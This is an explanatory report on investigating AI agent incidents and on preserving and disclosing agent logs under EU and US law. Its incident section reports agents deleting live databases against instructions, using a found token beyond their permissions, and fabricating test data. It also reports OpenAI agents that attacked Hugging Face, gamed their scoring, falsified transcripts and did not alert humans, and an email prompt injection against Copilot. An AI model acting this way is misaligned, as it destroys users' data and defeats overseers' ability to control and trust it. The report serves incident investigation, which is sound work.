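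The rule covers authorities and others involved in applying the Act. It doesn't cover an applicant who receives the log in a lawsuit, so the firm would need a protective order from the court. If the log contains encrypted reasoning, the software firm can hand over only the encrypted version. The authority would have to get the readable text from the model provider, if the provider still has it or can decrypt it.

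## Reconstructing what an agent did after an incident

Suppose the warehouse applicant lives in Germany and writes to the company on 3 April 2028, enclosing a valid forklift licence. The company has to work out what its agent did 24 days earlier. It should treat three questions separately, because a log helps answer some more than others.

| Question | In the warehouse case | What a log can contribute | What else the investigator needs |
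|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Which name did the second agent search for? | Often the whole answer, if the recorder captured the step | The tools' own records, as a check |
| What caused it? | Would the applicant have passed with the right name? | Possible causes, and evidence against some of them | The agent's settings, and test runs |
| Who is responsible? | Who should have noticed the misspelling? | Who acted, who approved, and within what limits | Contracts, company policy and the law |

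Investigators can easily jump from the first question to the third. The log shows that recruiter R-12 approved the rejection, but R-12 had the case open for only 24 seconds and could not see that the licence search used the wrong name.

### Securing the evidence

The company first has to stop deletion, because some of the evidence may be gone within days. It deleted the purely technical data about this run on 24 March, under its own schedule. If the model provider keeps prompts and replies for 30 days, it will delete its copy on 9 April, so the software firm should ask for that copy at once. The verification firm also has to stop deleting data.

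The company also has to prevent further harm without destroying evidence. Restarting an agent can erase the text it was working with. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) collected the views of 23 experts on reporting attacks against agents. They warn that text an attacker has manipulated may exist only briefly, before or during a run. Unless the agent is still doing damage, the investigator should save its memory, its scheduled tasks and a list of its credentials before anyone restarts it. Meanwhile, the company could leave the agent running and hold all rejections at the mail gateway.

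The next step is to copy the logs and everything needed to interpret them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups what an investigator needs into three categories.

| Category | What to copy in the warehouse case | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | All 25 entries and their payloads, the instructions to both agents, and any written reasoning | What each component received and produced |
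| System documentation and access | Version 4.2.1 with its settings and change log, the code around the model, and a way to run the same model again | Whether a recent change introduced the fault |
| Tool information | The register tool's version, instructions, access rights and errors | Whether the tool failed or the agent misused it |

Much of the information needed to reconstruct an incident is too sensitive to publish. Ezell and colleagues propose that the incident report include the exact model version, a description of the tools and a redacted log. Under their proposal, developers and deployers would keep the full prompts, reasoning and tool replies and give them to investigators on request. A customer with a zero-retention agreement may have no further records to provide.

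If someone may have attacked the agent, Pustozerova and colleagues would also want a record of what it read from and wrote to its memory, which identity it used for each tool call, and what it could have done as well as what it did. If the recruitment agent had permission to delete applications but never used it, that permission didn't cause this rejection, though the company should still remove it. Pustozerova and colleagues also point out that an attacker can plant instructions a little at a time, so the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone notices the attack.

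Whoever makes the copies should hash each file, record where and when they got it, and work on a second copy. The investigator can then check the log's hash chain and anchors. A broken chain needs to be explained, but the cause could be scheduled deletion or a software fault rather than tampering.

#### What a provider may not change

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities.

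The provider must also investigate, but under Article 73(6) it must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the software firm rewrote the live agent's instructions to see whether the mistake went away, it could destroy the conditions an authority would want to examine. Testing a copy avoids this. The wording covers investigations, so it doesn't clearly prohibit an emergency stop, but the firm should save the existing version first.

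Only certain harms count as serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to property, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Misspelling one applicant's name probably doesn't qualify, but systematically marking down applicants with foreign names could. Pustozerova and colleagues note that a successful attack on an agent qualifies only if it leads to one of these harms. They say the reporting duty starts on 2 August 2026. The requirements for high-risk hiring systems don't start until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether the provider of a recruitment agent has to report anything before then.

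### Building one timeline

The investigator then combines the parties' records into one list, keeping each original time next to the corrected one. In this example, the verification firm's clock was wrong.

| Time in the record | Corrected time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:30:52 | 14:30:52 | Tool gateway | Sends a request to check "Katarzyna Nowak" |
| 14:31:29 | Between 14:30:52 and 14:30:57 | Verification firm, V-5531 | Searches the register for "Katarzyna Novak" |
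| 14:30:57 | 14:30:57 | Tool gateway | Receives "no match" |
| 14:31:20 | 14:31:20 | Agent framework | Records a score of 41 |
| 14:31:38 | 14:31:38 | Tool gateway | Receives the proposed rejection |
| 14:32:05 | 14:32:05 | Approval system | R-12 approves message 7c1e |
| 14:32:06 | 14:32:06 | Mail service | Receives message 7c1e |

The search must have happened after the request left and before the reply arrived, so the firm's clock was between 32 and 37 seconds fast. An investigator who trusted that clock would conclude that the agent scored the applicant before anyone searched the register, and might waste days looking for a fault in the order of the steps.

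Some records need interpreting before they can go on the timeline. An agent that operates a web browser may leave an entry such as "clicked at 640, 212", and the investigator has to find out that the agent clicked the "approve" button. The timeline should keep the original entry beside the interpretation, in case the interpretation is wrong.

### Tracing authority and inputs

Working backwards from the harm is usually quickest. At each step, the investigator asks who permitted the action and what information led to it. The mail service sent the rejection because R-12 had approved it. R-12 approved a proposal based on the score of 41, which depended partly on the "no match" reply. That reply came from a search for Novak, although the name in the request was Nowak.

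The delegation entry shows what the timeline doesn't, that the second agent had permission to search one register for one person. It searched for somebody else, so strictly speaking it exceeded its authority, although nobody intended it to.

The investigator should also read the exact text each agent received, including the CV, because hidden instructions can steer even an agent with the right permissions. Pustozerova and colleagues list possible sources of trouble besides the person who set the task, including the data given to the second agent, a malicious agent or tool, and faulty communication between agents.

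### Testing rival explanations

Ezell and colleagues adapt methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, which treat an accident as the result of a chain of causes. They look for three kinds of cause:

- System factors are part of how the agent was built, such as its training, its standing instructions and the code around the model.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular task, such as an unclear request, an unavailable tool or a malicious web page.
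- Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

One incident can involve all three. If the second agent changed the spelling, that would be a cognitive error. A system factor might be that no program compared the two names, and a contextual factor might be that the register accepts only exact matches.

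The investigator should write down several explanations before choosing one, and look for evidence that would count against each.

| Explanation for "no match" | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The second agent changed the name | The request has "Nowak" and the search has "Novak" | The register operator's own record has "Nowak" |
| The register had no entry for this person on 10 March | The right name leads to an entry created later | The entry is older than the search |
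| The register was offline, and the tool reported this as "no match" | The firm's log shows an error | Other searches succeeded in the same minute |

More than one explanation can be true. If the agent misspelled the name and the register also had no entry that day, the right spelling wouldn't have helped.

When records are missing, investigators may be unable to tell which of several explanations is correct. In 2025, researchers found a vulnerability called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues found that the public information doesn't show whether the model mistook the instructions for a legitimate request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The two explanations might call for different repairs. To find out which happened, an investigator would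 need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of Microsoft's defences.

The company can test whether the licence result decided the outcome by rerunning the scoring step on a copy of the agent that can't reach the real mail service. Suppose it runs the step 50 times with "no match" and 50 times with "match", changing nothing else. If 49 scores in the first group fall below 60 and only two in the second do, the licence result almost certainly made the difference. The company could test for bias in the same way, by changing only the applicant's name. Both tests work only if the same model is still available.

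The company should then look for the same fault in other cases, since the applicant who complained may be one of hundreds affected. It can compare the name in every request with the name in the verification firm's record, starting with the other searches from that day.

The final report should also list what nobody can establish. The company could probably prove that the second agent searched for the wrong name, but perhaps not why it changed the spelling. It can't show whether R-12 read the CV during those 24 seconds. The report should mention that the technical data deleted on 24 March might have contained a relevant error, even if the investigator thinks this unlikely.

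### Three incidents

#### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* reports that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The agent also reportedly produced fake data and test results.

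Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, but the public evidence of its cause is much weaker. It consists largely of screenshots, reported by SFist (2025), in which the agent described a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". The agent also told Lemkin that the database could not be restored, but according to his later post, reproduced by LatestLY, the restoration worked. If the agent was wrong about something Lemkin could check, its account of its own motives deserves little trust.

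These public accounts don't include the exact command, the agent's input at the time, or a record of what it had permission to do, so outsiders can't tell whether the instruction to freeze the code was still in that input when the agent deleted the database. Replit may have those records.

Restoring the data could also have destroyed evidence, because Replit's rollback function resets the conversation with the AI along with the database, according to a description quoted in The Stack. A customer should save the conversation before rolling back.

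Fortune (2025) reported that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones. The lack of separation was probably a cause of the loss, and Replit could fix it without knowing why the agent issued the command.

#### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, is a first-hand account of an incident that the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates to 24 April 2026. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

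What happened is much clearer here than in the Replit case, because Crane published the request that the agent sent, and Railway published the same request in its own account. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, confirms that the request carried a valid token and that Railway's system treated it like any other command. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. An authorization record that contained only "token valid" would not have shown that the token allowed more than Crane intended.

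Crane also asked the agent why it had made the deletion. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession and treats it as the agent "on the record", but the agent wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question that assumed it was at fault. The agent may have guessed, as it said, but an investigator would need to check this against the text it had read and what it wrote before sending the request. Crane's post includes neither.

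The incident had several causes. A narrower token would have blocked the request, a confirmation step might have stopped it, and separate backups would have limited the damage. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, but someone else might ask why the token was in a file the agent could read. Investigators can't tell from the request how to divide the blame.

First-hand accounts can also go out of date quickly. Crane wrote that the latest recoverable backup was three months old and that Railway couldn't say whether it could recover anything newer. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware.

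#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two people from METR, an independent AI evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI didn't pay METR, but it provided free use of its models and could redact non-public information.

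The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. Its 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' runs, which included the agents' written reasoning.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they seem to have mainly aimed to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but no case in which an agent actually alerted one.

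The first evidence OpenAI supplied was very incomplete. By the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, mostly chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, most of those agents were missing from the set. A larger check by OpenAI put the coverage at roughly 30%. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. With this set, METR's software traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact tool call and six more to a likely agent. The investigators learned only from this set that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts.

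At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls. An agent could appear to run one command while a different one ran. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents' reasoning linked these experiments to a scoring system that they expected to read the transcripts. OpenAI wasn't using such a system. All the cases METR found were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. A company whose agent can tamper with the machine it runs on should therefore check important tool calls against the receiving system's records.

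Other problems were more ordinary:

- The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. METR estimated them from moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date. In a check on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours.
- Most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' working environments had been reset.
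- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By the day before, agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages, but an earlier copy would have removed the doubt.
- Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why.

The evidence shows fairly well what happened, but only partly why. The impossible tasks help explain why agents looked for ways to cheat, but not why these models were willing to attack another company. METR couldn't rerun the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. The investigation also didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, which matters for assigning responsibility. The Decoder reports that METR wants root-cause investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour,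 and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Searching records that are too long to read

A person can read the 25 entries about one applicant in a few minutes, but many of the transcripts at OpenAI were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). An investigator needs software to find the important steps in transcripts that long.

An incident is easier to reconstruct when the log stores details in separate fields. In the Agent Flight Recorder's search test, Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and measured precision, the share of search results that were relevant. Searches that used the log's fields scored 1.0. A text search scored 0.013 when looking for the safety check on a destructive command (one relevant result out of 79) and 0.077 when looking for whether another agent had delegated the command (one out of 13). The field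 searches could also follow links from a malicious document to the harmful action. The plain log didn't contain those links.

The comparison exaggerates the advantage. The field search specified the exact rule, while the text search used general words such as "guardrail", so a more specific text search might have done much better. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted the failures, chose the questions and ran each test once. They acknowledge that their baseline was a plain log rather than a mature auditing product, and that they didn't test real investigators on real incidents. The test therefore doesn't show how much time an investigator would save.

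Finding the cause of a failure is harder than finding a log entry. In 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues published Who&When, a collection of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People had marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. At best, automated methods identified the agent in 53.5% of runs and the step in 14.2%. In *TRAIL* (2025), Deshpande and colleagues asked models to find and classify the errors in 148 traces, and the best model scored 11%.

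Models have improved a lot since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what they can do now. METR's tracing of 93 of 100 messages shows that by August 2026 a model could reliably find one action among more than a thousand long transcripts. But finding who wrote a message is easier than deciding which mistake mattered, because the investigator can check the first answer against the text.

METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and had more trouble with its judgement. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was examining. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description, and the model didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The same model had also powered about 5%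 of the agents in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that it had given a misleading account on purpose.

An investigator can reduce these risks by using a model from another provider and by planting a few known faults in a copy of the log to see how many the model finds. The model should cite the entry behind each claim, and a person should read that entry before the claim goes into the report.

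## Preserving, disclosing and proving agent records in court

Suppose the warehouse applicant, Katarzyna Nowak, lives in California instead of Germany. On 3 April 2028, her lawyer sends the company her forklift licence and announces a discrimination claim in federal court. One misspelled name isn't enough to prove discrimination, so she claims that the agents get Polish names wrong more often than other names and therefore reject qualified Polish applicants more often. US federal employment law covers practices that exclude a group disproportionately without a good business reason, even if nobody intended it. To prove such a pattern, Nowak needs logs about many other applicants.

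### When deletion has to stop

In US federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files one. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a leading decision, Laura Zubulake had complained about her employer, the bank UBS, to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in August 2001. The court held that the bank's duty had begun that April, because her colleagues already expected her to sue.

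The lawyer's letter clearly triggers the hiring company's duty to preserve records. A friendly email from Nowak asking it to reconsider might not, but preserving one application takes so little effort that the company should do it anyway. If Nowak files a charge with the Commission, the federal hiring-records rule also requires the company to keep all relevant personnel records until the case is over.

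The company then needs a legal hold that stops its deletion programs. Because Nowak's claim is about a pattern, the hold has to cover other applicants' licence searches too. California's four-year retention period already protects most of these records, but it doesn't cover the verification firm's copies or the technical data that the company deletes after 14 days.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a court may do when a party loses electronic records. It applies only if the party should have preserved the records, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures no stronger than necessary to cure the harm. The court must find that the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence before it may presume that the records were unfavourable, give the jury a similar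 instruction, or decide the case against that party. Before the current rule took effect in 2015, some courts allowed such a presumption even when the deletion was only careless.

| What is missing | What happened | Likely result under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|---|
| Response times and retries | The company deleted them on schedule on 24 March | None, unless it already expected a claim |
| The model provider's copy of the prompts | The provider deleted it on 9 April, but the software firm has another | None, because the company can replace it |
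| The image of the recruiter's screen | Nobody switched off a clean-up program, which deleted it in May | The court might bar the company from arguing that the screen showed the error |
| The record of the licence search | A manager deleted it after reading the lawyer's letter | The court may presume that it would have helped Nowak |
| The name the second agent searched for | No system ever recorded it | None, because nobody lost a record |

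### What the company has to disclose

Under Rule 26, each side can demand information that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, the court considers the importance of the issues, the amount of money involved, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the information would help, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. Nowak has almost no access to the logs and the company has nearly all of it, which favours disclosure.

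The agent runs about 730,000 licence searches a year. If Nowak asked for a year of complete payloads, she would receive the CVs of 730,000 people, and the company could reasonably object. She could instead ask for three items from a random sample of 20,000 searches: the name in the request, the name the second agent searched for, and the result.

Suppose the sample contains 1,000 Polish names, 20 of which differ between request and search, and 19,000 other names, 38 of which differ. The error rates are then 2% and 0.2%, a gap that chance alone would very rarely produce. Nowak would still have to show that the errors changed who got through the screening.

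#### Records that vendors hold

A party must produce records in its "possession, custody, or control". Federal courts disagree about what control means. Those in California generally ask whether the party has a legal right to obtain the records on demand, while those in New York may also count a practical ability to get them. A contract that lets a company export a software firm's logs therefore gives the company control of those logs.

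The verification firm's record is harder to obtain if the contract doesn't mention it. Nowak can subpoena the firm, but usually not until the two sides have met to plan the exchange of evidence. Until it receives a subpoena, an outside firm generally has no duty to preserve records for somebody else's lawsuit, so it could lawfully delete the record of the search for "Novak". Nowak's lawyer should write to the verification firm on the same day as to the company, and could also sue the firm if California law treats it as acting for the employer.

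#### Privilege and protective orders

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. The log isn't such a communication, and forwarding it to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged. Another rule protects material a party prepares because it expects litigation, which may cover test runs that the company's lawyers order after the letter. But in 2020, a federal court made Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway for business reasons. A company that wants confidential legal analysis should keep it separate from its ordinary incident report.

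Trade secrets and other applicants' data aren't privileged, but a protective order can limit who sees them and for what purpose. Such orders often replace names with codes. In Nowak's case that would remove the evidence from the records, because the parties disagree about the spelling of the names. The court could instead allow only the two sides' experts to see the names.

### The OpenAI log orders

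The best-known rulings on AI logs come from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar suits. They argue that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces the articles for users. ChatGPT's output logs show what it reproduced, so the publishers wanted OpenAI to stop deleting them.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked to delete. OpenAI objected that users expect deletion and that many countries' privacy laws require it. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would set these chats aside, and the publishers had argued that there were a great many. On 13 May, Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even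 where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang 2025).

Wang refused to reconsider three days later, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein found it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. This seems a weak reason to keep so many private conversations, since people delete chats for many reasons. But nobody could have tested the inference once OpenAI had deleted the chats, and the order did not give the publishers access to them.

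In October 2025, Wang ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats, effective 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved.

#### Twenty million conversations

The next dispute was about disclosing logs, and in November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, and the order didn't affect business customers or developers who use OpenAI's API. The law firm Anderson Kill adds that the sample excluded temporary and deleted chats.

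OpenAI argued that the conversations were mostly irrelevant and that disclosure would invade its users' privacy. It offered to search for conversations involving the publishers' work and produce only those. Wang rejected this because chats without the publishers' content could also be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang found that three safeguards dealt with the privacy concerns: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million (at most 0.2% of the total), the removal of identifying details, and an existing protective order. Stein affirmed the orders in January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

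A court could apply the same reasoning to the hiring company. The company might offer Nowak only the searches in which the two names differ, but she also needs the searches with correct names to calculate an error rate.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs predate a filter that OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. Wang also found that the employee OpenAI chose to testify on its behalf was not properly prepared, according to the order quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). A hiring company would likewise have to send a witness who knows how its agent's logs work. If it bought the agent, it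 may need an engineer from the software firm to brief that witness.

#### The request for sanctions

The two sides were already arguing in January 2026 over whether OpenAI had properly kept its logs, as Lidgett (2026), in *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL*, reported. Wang put off a decision on sanctions in March. The publishers then filed a longer motion on 9 July. In it, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI:

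- deleted or compressed billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, and went on deleting after the preservation order
- replaced millions of the logs they had requested for the sample with others
- removed so much text from the 20 million logs that they were "unusable"
- told the court that it couldn't search its logs and training data for their articles, although it had already done so

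They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs, to find that the logs show or would have shown substantial copying, and to tell the jury so. They also want their costs. They rely on Rule 37(e) for the lost logs and on Rule 37(b), which allows sanctions for disobeying a court order without requiring an intent to destroy evidence.

OpenAI calls the allegations "blatantly false". Its spokesperson argues in Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) that the publishers' case is weakening and that they are trying to invade the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the case. Redactions hide much of the testimony behind the motion, so outsiders can't judge how strong the motion is. The court had apparently not ruled on it by early December 2026.

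#### Cases about agents' own logs

All these orders concern conversations, not records of tool calls. Anderson Kill wrote that the case may become the first significant test of whether litigants can obtain AI system logs. If so, rulings on agents' action logs are probably rare. *Mobley v. Workday* is closer to Nowak's claim. In that case, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him and others. In 2025, a federal court in California allowed the age-discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of a large group. Such a case could easily depend on what the software recorded about each applicant, even though it isn't about an agent that sends emails or delegates tasks.

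Disclosing an agent's log will often be easier to justify than disclosing a stranger's chats. The record of the licence search directly shows how the company treated Nowak, whereas most of the 20 million conversations have nothing to do with newspapers.

### Getting a log admitted as evidence

A party that wants to show an agent's log to a jury first has to authenticate it. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the party says it is. For machine records, a witness can describe the system and show that it produces an accurate result.

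Since 2017, a written certificate can often replace that witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as the mail gateway's log. For these, a qualified person certifies how the system works. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. The person who made or checked the copy normally certifies that the copy and the original have the same hash. The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

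These certificates prove that a record is authentic, but not that it is accurate. Furman (2026) points out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the other side can still object that the information is unreliable. Furman chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules.

#### What a hash proves

| Question for the court | Does a matching hash answer it? | What else would help |
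|---|---|---|
| Is the exhibit identical to the file that the company exported on 4 April? | Yes, if someone reliable computed the first hash that day | A note of who did so, and how |
| Did the entry already exist in this form on 10 March? | Only if an outsider received a hash covering it that day | A timestamp or anchor |
| Did the mail gateway write it? | No | A signature, and evidence of who could use the key |
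| Is the log complete? | No | The tools' own records |
| Did the second agent search for the right name? | No | The register operator's record |

A matching hash therefore doesn't prove that the log is true. If the hashes don't match but the company can explain why, for instance by showing that the export changed the date format, the judge may still admit the log and let the jury decide how much of it to believe.

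#### The hearsay question

Hearsay is a statement someone made outside the current hearing that a party offers as proof that it is true. Courts usually exclude it, with many exceptions, because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. The federal definition covers only statements by people, so a record that a machine produces by itself generally isn't hearsay. An agent's log contains both people's statements and machine-produced records.

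| Item | Who offers it, and why | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "Accepted, 14:32:08" from the mail server | Either side, to prove delivery | Not hearsay, because no person made the statement |
| A note by recruiter R-12, "No licence, agree" | Nowak, against the company | Not hearsay, because it is the opposing party's own statement |
| The same note | The company, to prove that R-12 checked the case | Hearsay, unless the exception for regular business records applies |
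| The reply "no match" | The company, to explain the rejection | Not hearsay, because the reply mattered whether or not it was true |
| The same reply | The company, to prove that Nowak had no licence | Disputable, because people typed the register's entries |
| The agent's written reasoning | Either side | Probably not hearsay under current law |

The business-records exception requires, among other things, that someone made the record at about the time of the event and that the company makes such records regularly. A log that the gateway writes for every application fits these requirements much better than an account that a manager compiles after the letter arrives.

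Some lawyers worry about how evidence law treats AI-generated text. A witness generally can't repeat what another person concluded, but no rule clearly stops the witness from repeating what an AI system concluded. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes a forthcoming article in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to AI statements. Courts could then use the existing hearsay exceptions to sort reliable statements from unreliable ones. Furman's committee disagrees with this approach because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, which an AI process can't undergo. It has looked to the rules on expert witnesses instead.

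#### Proposed Rule 707

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert witness and a human giving the same opinion would have to qualify as an expert. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, and public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Many commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad.

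In May 2026, the committee redrafted proposed Rule 707 to cover "artificial intelligence" and ordinarily require an expert, but decided not to publish the new version yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes that the committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by November officials were moving slowly toward shelving the project.

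Most of the recruitment agent's log would fall outside the draft, because an entry such as "the gateway sent message 7c1e" isn't an expert opinion. The score of 41 could fall within it if the company offered the score to prove that Nowak was a weak candidate, but probably not if Nowak offered it to show how the agent had treated her, because nobody would then be asking the jury to trust the score. An AI-written analysis of thousands of log entries is perhaps the most likely to be covered.

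According to the draft's explanatory note, judges should look at what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. Under such a rule, a company that logged too little might be unable to use its own agent's conclusions as evidence.

The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) on fabricated evidence and is holding it in reserve. A party alleging an AI forgery would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item was forged. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Anyone can now have a model write a convincing log, though, so a hash that an outsider received before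 the dispute would be useful under either standard.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless.

The directive would rarely help a rejected applicant. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. It doesn't cover a lost job opportunity, and according to its introduction, discrimination alone doesn't create liability. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped people harmed by high-risk AI to obtain evidence, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

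A rejected applicant in Germany would rely on discrimination law and, for access to the data, on the GDPR. The missing log could still count against the employer. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of Galina Meister, whom a German company had rejected twice without an interview or an explanation. The Court held that she had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that a national court could consider the company's refusal to give her any information when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

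The directive matters more for agents that can injure people or destroy their data. Suppose an AI system that adjusts insulin pumps gives a patient too much insulin. The patient normally has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. Under Article 9, if the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate and take account of trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, so unexplained codes may not be enough.

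Article 10 then lists situations in which the court must presume that the product was defective. The manufacturer may rebut the presumption.

| What happened to the pump's log | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer has it but disobeys the disclosure order | The court presumes a defect |
| The system couldn't create the log, although EU law required it to | The court presumes a defect, and the directive's introduction gives this very example |
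| The manufacturer lawfully deleted it before anyone complained | No automatic presumption |
| The manufacturer deleted it after the patient complained | Unclear, because the log is no longer at its disposal; national rules on lost evidence may apply |

Even when the manufacturer has deleted the log lawfully, the court must still presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, despite any disclosure, and the patient shows that a defect is likely. The same applies to the link between the defect and the injury. A missing log could help the patient show that proof is excessively difficult, but it wouldn't by itself make a defect likely.

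Liability generally lasts ten years after the manufacturer puts the product on the market, much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. A manufacturer that deletes all its logs after six months may comply with the AI Act but have no logs left to rebut a presumption in year four.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

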